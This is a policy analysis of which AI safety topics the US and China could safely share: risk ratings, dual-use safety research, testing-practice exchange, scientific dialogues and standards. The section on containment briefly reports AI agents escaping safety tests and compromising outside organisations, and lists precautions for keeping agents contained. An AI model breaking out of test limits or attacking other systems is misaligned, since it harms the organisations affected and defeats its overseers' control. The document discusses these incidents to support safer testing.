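Shared protocols raise the fewest security concerns because they mostly record what everyone involved already knows. Examples include a common definition of an AI incident and criteria for judging companies' safety frameworks. Chinese institutions have relevant experience, since the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT) has published voluntary safety commitments that 17 companies signed in a first round.

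### Weak points in the ratings

The ratings are expert judgements not based on probabilities, and they are not made on the same basis for all four areas. Verification and protocols score well partly because Bucknall and colleagues assume that the partners will leave out anything sensitive. The same assumption would make evaluations look safer too. Partners can, for example, test whether a model gives biased answers without discussing weapons. A government should therefore judge each item it might share individually, whichever area it belongs to.

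Infrastructure has the worst ratings of the four areas, but the risks within it vary widely. It includes UK AISI's Inspect software, which anyone can already download, and a proposed international computing cluster for safety research, which a partner could secretly use to train a dangerous model.

The "minimal to moderate" rating for joint testing is now too low for unreleased models that are as good as Mythos at finding software flaws. In 2025 Bucknall and colleagues thought there was little chance that a rival with access to a model could do harm completely undetected, but a tester could now use such a model to look for real flaws under cover of a hacking test.

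The ratings also cover only risk, not how much good the work would do or whether governments would agree to it. ChinaTalk's *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety* argues that China is reluctant to offer the transparency on which traditional arms control depends, and may see proposed deals as a covert way to contain its rise. Verification may therefore be one of the safest subjects for joint research but also one of the hardest to put into practice, because it requires letting a rival carry out checks.

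### Safety research that also makes models stronger

Safety and capability are especially hard to separate in training and elicitation. Training a model on human ratings makes it both better behaved and more useful. Prompting is an even simpler example. In 2022 Kojima and colleagues found that adding "Let's think step by step" to a question raised one model's score on a set of arithmetic problems from 17.7% to 78.7%. Bucknall and colleagues point out that developers have since built the instruction into some reasoning models.

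Safety methods that make AI agents more reliable can also have military uses. An agent that follows its instructions 95% of the time at each step will complete a 20-step task about 36% of the time. If a safety method raises the rate for each step to 99%, the agent will complete the task about 82% of the time. That would make the agent safer to use in a hospital, but it would also help an army plan drone flights.

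RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) warns that sharing safety techniques could make China a stronger competitor, because more controllable AI would be more likely to be used in critical civilian and military systems. China's army might also come to trust systems that were slightly safer but still unreliable, one of which might then set off a crisis. Chinese researchers will probably discover most of the same techniques eventually, but RAND thinks even a lead of a few months could matter.

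This is a good argument for withholding unpublished training methods. It is much weaker for research that leaves the model unchanged, such as a tool for checking which version of a model someone tested. It doesn't apply to published work, which Chinese researchers can already read. For the remaining cases, officials could ask whether a developer with no interest in safety would want the result. If so, they should treat the work as capability research, whatever its title.

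### The plan to exchange testing practice

In his speech on 10 November, Treasury Secretary Bessent said he expected the two countries "to exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", according to The Straits Times. This went further than the passages ChinaTechNews quoted from the governments' September statements, which did not mention testing.

The exchange on testing is still only an expectation, and no public document sets out what it would contain. Bessent said in the same speech that the two countries' interests would not always coincide and that nobody should have illusions about their differences. AsiaOne reported that the agreement he brought back from Shenzhen was about keeping humans involved in military decisions.

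Bessent's earlier remarks suggest a narrower purpose. In May he said the talks would look for best practices to keep AI models away from "nonstate actors", according to Semafor. Protecting model weights from theft and screening customers would serve that purpose more directly than comparing test scores.

"Best practice" could mean anything from a blank form to a method for breaking a model's safeguards. The possible contents run from safe to unsafe roughly as follows:

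| Content | Example | Reason for its place |
|---|---|---|
| Governance procedures | Who can stop a release, and when outside testers become involved | They describe an organisation, and companies already publish many of them |
| Reporting formats | Boxes for the model version, number of attempts, tools allowed and margin of error | A blank form contains no results |
| Generic test design | Held-back questions, comparisons with human experts, checks on automated graders | It applies to any subject and is mostly public, though it might help a rival measure its own progress |
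| Elicitation methods | Prompts, tools and tuning that raise hacking scores | The recipient can use them to get more out of its own models |
| Weapons-related tasks | Questions about pathogens, realistic targets, marking guides | They reveal what specialists know about weapons and defences |

Governance procedures, reporting formats and generic test design are safe enough to share by default, with some exceptions. For example, an official could explain that a developer protects its unreleased weights, but describing those protections in detail would help someone steal them.

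Only the specialised elicitation methods need guarding. An American tester could tell a Chinese counterpart that agents need enough time and suitable tools, but should withhold the set of tools that doubled a model's success at breaking into networks.

#### Nuclear, biological and chemical tests

Weapons-related tasks are at the bottom of the table, but Asia Society suggests that chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks may be the easiest subject for an early technical exchange. Neither government wants terrorists or more countries to acquire such weapons. China's AI Safety Governance Framework, which a national standards committee and CNCERT updated in September 2025, lists this kind of misuse and grades risks by severity, so the two sides would have a Chinese document to start from.

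Some details can be unsafe for the two governments to discuss even when both want to prevent the same harm. They could still agree that developers should not publish the weights of a model that gives a beginner substantial help in making a pathogen. They could also compare methods for measuring that help without exchanging any questions about real pathogens.

Cooperation on cyber tests would be more difficult. Under the June 2026 executive order, American security agencies are developing a classified benchmark to determine which models are advanced enough for special review. Asia Society explains that publishing the thresholds could reveal sensitive information about American offensive and defensive operations. An American delegation couldn't tell China the thresholds, even if it wanted both countries to use the same ones. It could still discuss how to grade a test or how many attempts a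 model should get.

#### Keeping models inside the test

Containment, meaning ways to stop a model from escaping during testing, would suit Bessent's plan well. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July, and the German Marshall Fund's *A Small Opening for Global AI Safety* lists several related incidents. Anthropic found that its models had compromised three other organisations that month. Google's Gemini and Moonshot's Kimi K3 have also acted outside the intended limits of safety tests.

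Both countries therefore have a reason to compare precautions. Testers could exchange a checklist that covered cutting a test network off from the internet, using fake passwords, recording outgoing traffic and shutting down every copy of an agent at once. They could leave out the flaw that let an agent escape. A Chinese tester would learn little about American models from such a list, and better containment in China could prevent an agent from breaking into American computers.

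### What scientists from rival countries already do together

Scientists have been cooperating for much longer than their governments have. Stanford University's *AI Index* for 2022 found that American and Chinese researchers wrote more AI papers together than researchers from any other pair of countries. Their joint output had grown fivefold since 2010, and in 2021 it was 2.7 times that of Britain and China, the next most productive pair.

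Bucknall and colleagues report that in AI safety, China overtook Britain in 2017 as the main source of foreign co-authors for American researchers and has kept that position since. Most American safety papers have no foreign co-author at all. The comparison leaves out 2023 and 2024 because the data were incomplete, so it is poor evidence about cooperation today. It also counts a paper once for each foreign country, which inflates the total number of collaborations.

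These papers make safety research available to both countries, but the history of joint AI research also supports the critics. Microsoft opened a research laboratory in Beijing in 1998. In 2015 a team there introduced residual networks, which let information skip some of a model's layers and made it possible to train much deeper models. The method helped AI developers everywhere. The laboratory's first head, Kai-Fu Lee, later founded the Chinese AI company 01.AI. The laboratory thus advanced the global frontier and helped build a Chinese industry, the first two risks in the framework.

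#### The Singapore Consensus

In April 2025 more than 100 researchers and officials from 11 countries met in Singapore to agree on priorities for safety research. They included people from Tsinghua University, the Chinese Academy of Sciences, and leading American companies and universities. Their report, the *Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, divides the work into development (how to build trustworthy systems), assessment (how to measure their risks) and control (how to monitor and stop them once they are in use).

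The report proposes that competitors share work that gives nobody much advantage, as Boeing and Airbus share safety information. Its examples are some verification mechanisms, risk-management standards and risk evaluations. Bucknall and colleagues would largely agree about verification and standards, but they are more cautious about evaluations. The development research would need the most care, because a better way to make a model do what its developer wants can also make the model more capable.

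The meeting produced a shared agenda but no joint laboratory, fund or obligation to share results. The agenda is still useful to a government planning an exchange, because Chinese and American specialists have already agreed on a list of problems and a vocabulary for discussing them. It shows much less about whether Chinese state institutes would share unpublished work.

#### The International Dialogues on AI Safety

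The International Dialogues on AI Safety bring together senior scientists from China and the West. At their first meeting, in England in October 2023, participants called on AI developers to spend at least a third of their research budgets on safety. In Beijing the following March, they proposed red lines under which no AI system should copy or improve itself without human approval, seek power, help make weapons of mass destruction, carry out serious cyberattacks or deceive its makers.

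In Venice in September 2024, participants discussed emergency plans, safety guarantees from developers and independent research on verification. In Shanghai in July 2025, they asked developers to show that a model was safe before deploying it, and asked governments to agree on red lines that outsiders could check. Asia Society notes that the Chinese signatories of the red-line statements include Andrew Yao and Zhang Yaqin, two of the country's best-known computer scientists.

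The statements show that prominent Chinese scientists will publicly endorse strict limits on AI, but don't bind any government or company. A red line has little effect until there is an agreed test for whether it has been crossed. The dialogues' support for verification and the favourable ratings from Bucknall and colleagues are not independent of each other, because two of the paper's authors worked at the Safe AI Forum, which organises the dialogues.

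For five years the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, and Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy have also held less public unofficial meetings, where specialists discuss AI in national security in neutral countries. Brookings' *Laying the groundwork for US China AI dialogue* describes an effort to understand how each side decides to use AI in its security systems. The meetings continued through two American administrations and a pandemic, so they are at least more durable than the official talks, which lapsed after a single session in 2024.

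### Proposals from American and Chinese institutes

Most of the proposals published in 2026 favour exchanging knowledge over joint control of AI. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) calls its version "AI safety in parallel". It considers adopting the same measures far less important than each country getting better at building AI safely. The two countries would share selected information about new threats and about how to detect and reduce dangerous capabilities. They would do part of this in official talks and discuss the less sensitive subjects in unofficial dialogues.

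Sharing research, standards and testing practice fits Bucknall and colleagues' idea of coordination and avoids most of the problems of joint work. But research on the safety of frontier models is newer in China than in the United States, as the Carnegie Endowment acknowledges, so China would probably learn more. The exchange could still be worthwhile for the United States, because Americans use Chinese open-weight models and would benefit if Chinese developers tested them better before release. It would be a bad exchange if the lessons mainly helped Chinese developers build stronger models.

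Asia Society pays more attention to who would do the work. It expects a layered arrangement to develop over one to two years, with technical channels between expert bodies, political oversight, and small confidence-building measures on subjects such as cybersecurity and biological misuse. It reports that American officials, including those at CAISI, have not engaged seriously with China's AI safety specialists so far. The plan is realistic about the bureaucracies, but it would rely heavily on an American testing centre with a small budget and a Chinese network that does no testing itself.

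The choice of delegates has caused trouble before. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* describes the 2024 Geneva talks as a mismatch, because Washington sent technical experts and Beijing sent political and foreign policy officials. Asia Society thinks generalists dominated the American side too. On either account, few delegates could have compared testing methods with a counterpart. Sandia National Laboratories' *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025) recommends bringing more scientists into unofficial talks, including people from its own Cooperative Monitoring Center. Sandia has a stake in this recommendation, but it also has experience from the nuclear exchange of the 1990s.

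Brookings also lists Chinese access to American models as a question the dialogue has to settle, and the answer would greatly affect the risk. Officials could begin by discussing how to test a model and then be asked to demonstrate the method on an unreleased one. Agreeing at the start that the exchange covers only models already on sale would let them refuse without a quarrel.

The Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* makes a more ambitious proposal, that the two countries define urgent safety concerns and share AI research to help keep humans in control. Defining the concerns would carry little risk, but "AI research" is too broad a category for a security official to approve. Like Bessent's plan, the proposal would need to separate what is safe to share from what isn't.

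Xiao (2026) argues in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* that practical cooperation should exist alongside competition. Xiao, deputy director of the Tsinghua centre that meets with Brookings, finds it remarkable that the two governments went more than two years without an official AI dialogue. Daniel Castro, an American technology policy analyst, made a similar case in China Daily in November 2025. Castro would leave regulation aside and cooperate on research and data for detecting risks, evaluating models and responding to incidents. It is encouraging that American and Chinese authors propose similar subjects, though agreeing to cooperate on evaluation is easier than agreeing on what to hand over.

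### Are the safe topics worth discussing?

Sceptics can argue that these topics are safe because they don't matter. Sharing what both sides already know teaches neither of them anything, and sharing something valuable that only one side knows may help a rival. On this view, officials would spend months agreeing on definitions while the dangerous work continued in private, and their governments would take credit for cooperating. The German Marshall Fund says recent talks between the two countries have produced little besides frustration, although it thinks new ones could lay a foundation for something more serious.

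The argument does not account for the benefit of using the same testing methods. Suppose an American institute gives a model one attempt at each hacking task, a Chinese institute gives it ten, and both call a model dangerous if it solves at least half the tasks. A model with a 20% chance of success on each attempt would score about 20% in the American test and 89% in the Chinese one, so the two governments would reach opposite conclusions about the same model. An agreed reporting format that included the number of attempts would immediately show why the results differed, and the format itself contains no secrets.

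Containment is another counterexample, because the precautions are fairly ordinary and a failure can damage other countries. Verification research also matters, since neither government will accept serious limits on its own AI unless it can check the other's. The sceptics are more persuasive about general principles. A joint statement that developers should test their models thoroughly would be safe to sign, but it wouldn't require any developer to change anything.

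A deeper disagreement concerns relative gains. AI Frontiers' *America First Meets Safety First* observes that both countries want humanity to survive but have conflicting interests over who gains more power from AI. Someone who cares mainly about the American lead may reject an exchange that makes both countries safer if China benefits slightly more, while someone who thinks a serious accident is likely will accept some loss of relative advantage to prevent it. Classifying topics better can't settle that dispute, but it can reduce how much advantage is at stake.

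### Standards as a source of advantage

Standards contain few secrets, but they can affect whose products sell. Under a World Trade Organization agreement, countries are supposed to base their technical rules on international standards so that they don't favour their own companies. Bucknall and colleagues describe how this requirement can have the opposite effect. Chinese companies have pushed standards that suit them through the International Telecommunication Union, a United Nations agency, and China can then require foreign companies to follow those standards. Bucknall and colleagues add that such misuse is the exception and that the most influential standards bodies still work well.

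AI testing would offer similar opportunities. If an international standard required certified laboratories to hold a copy of every model they tested, Beijing could demand the weights of any American model on sale in China and say that it was only following the standard. Washington could likewise exploit a standard that accepted proof of a model's identity only from American chips, which would shut out developers who used Chinese ones.

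American officials also talk about standards as a way to spread their influence. In May, Bessent said that the United States would put "U.S. best practices, U.S. values" into AI rules and "roll those out to the world", according to The Daily Signal's *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*. He also doubted there would be any talks if China were ahead. Those remarks would give Chinese officials reason to treat an American proposal on testing practice as an attempt to write the rules first.

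Standards are harder to exploit if they specify results and leave the method open. For example, a standard could require a developer to show that the tested model is the one it sells, without naming a chip, a laboratory or a company. The drafters would still argue over what counts as proof. But if the United States stayed out of those arguments to avoid helping China, Chinese delegates would face less opposition in writing the standard.
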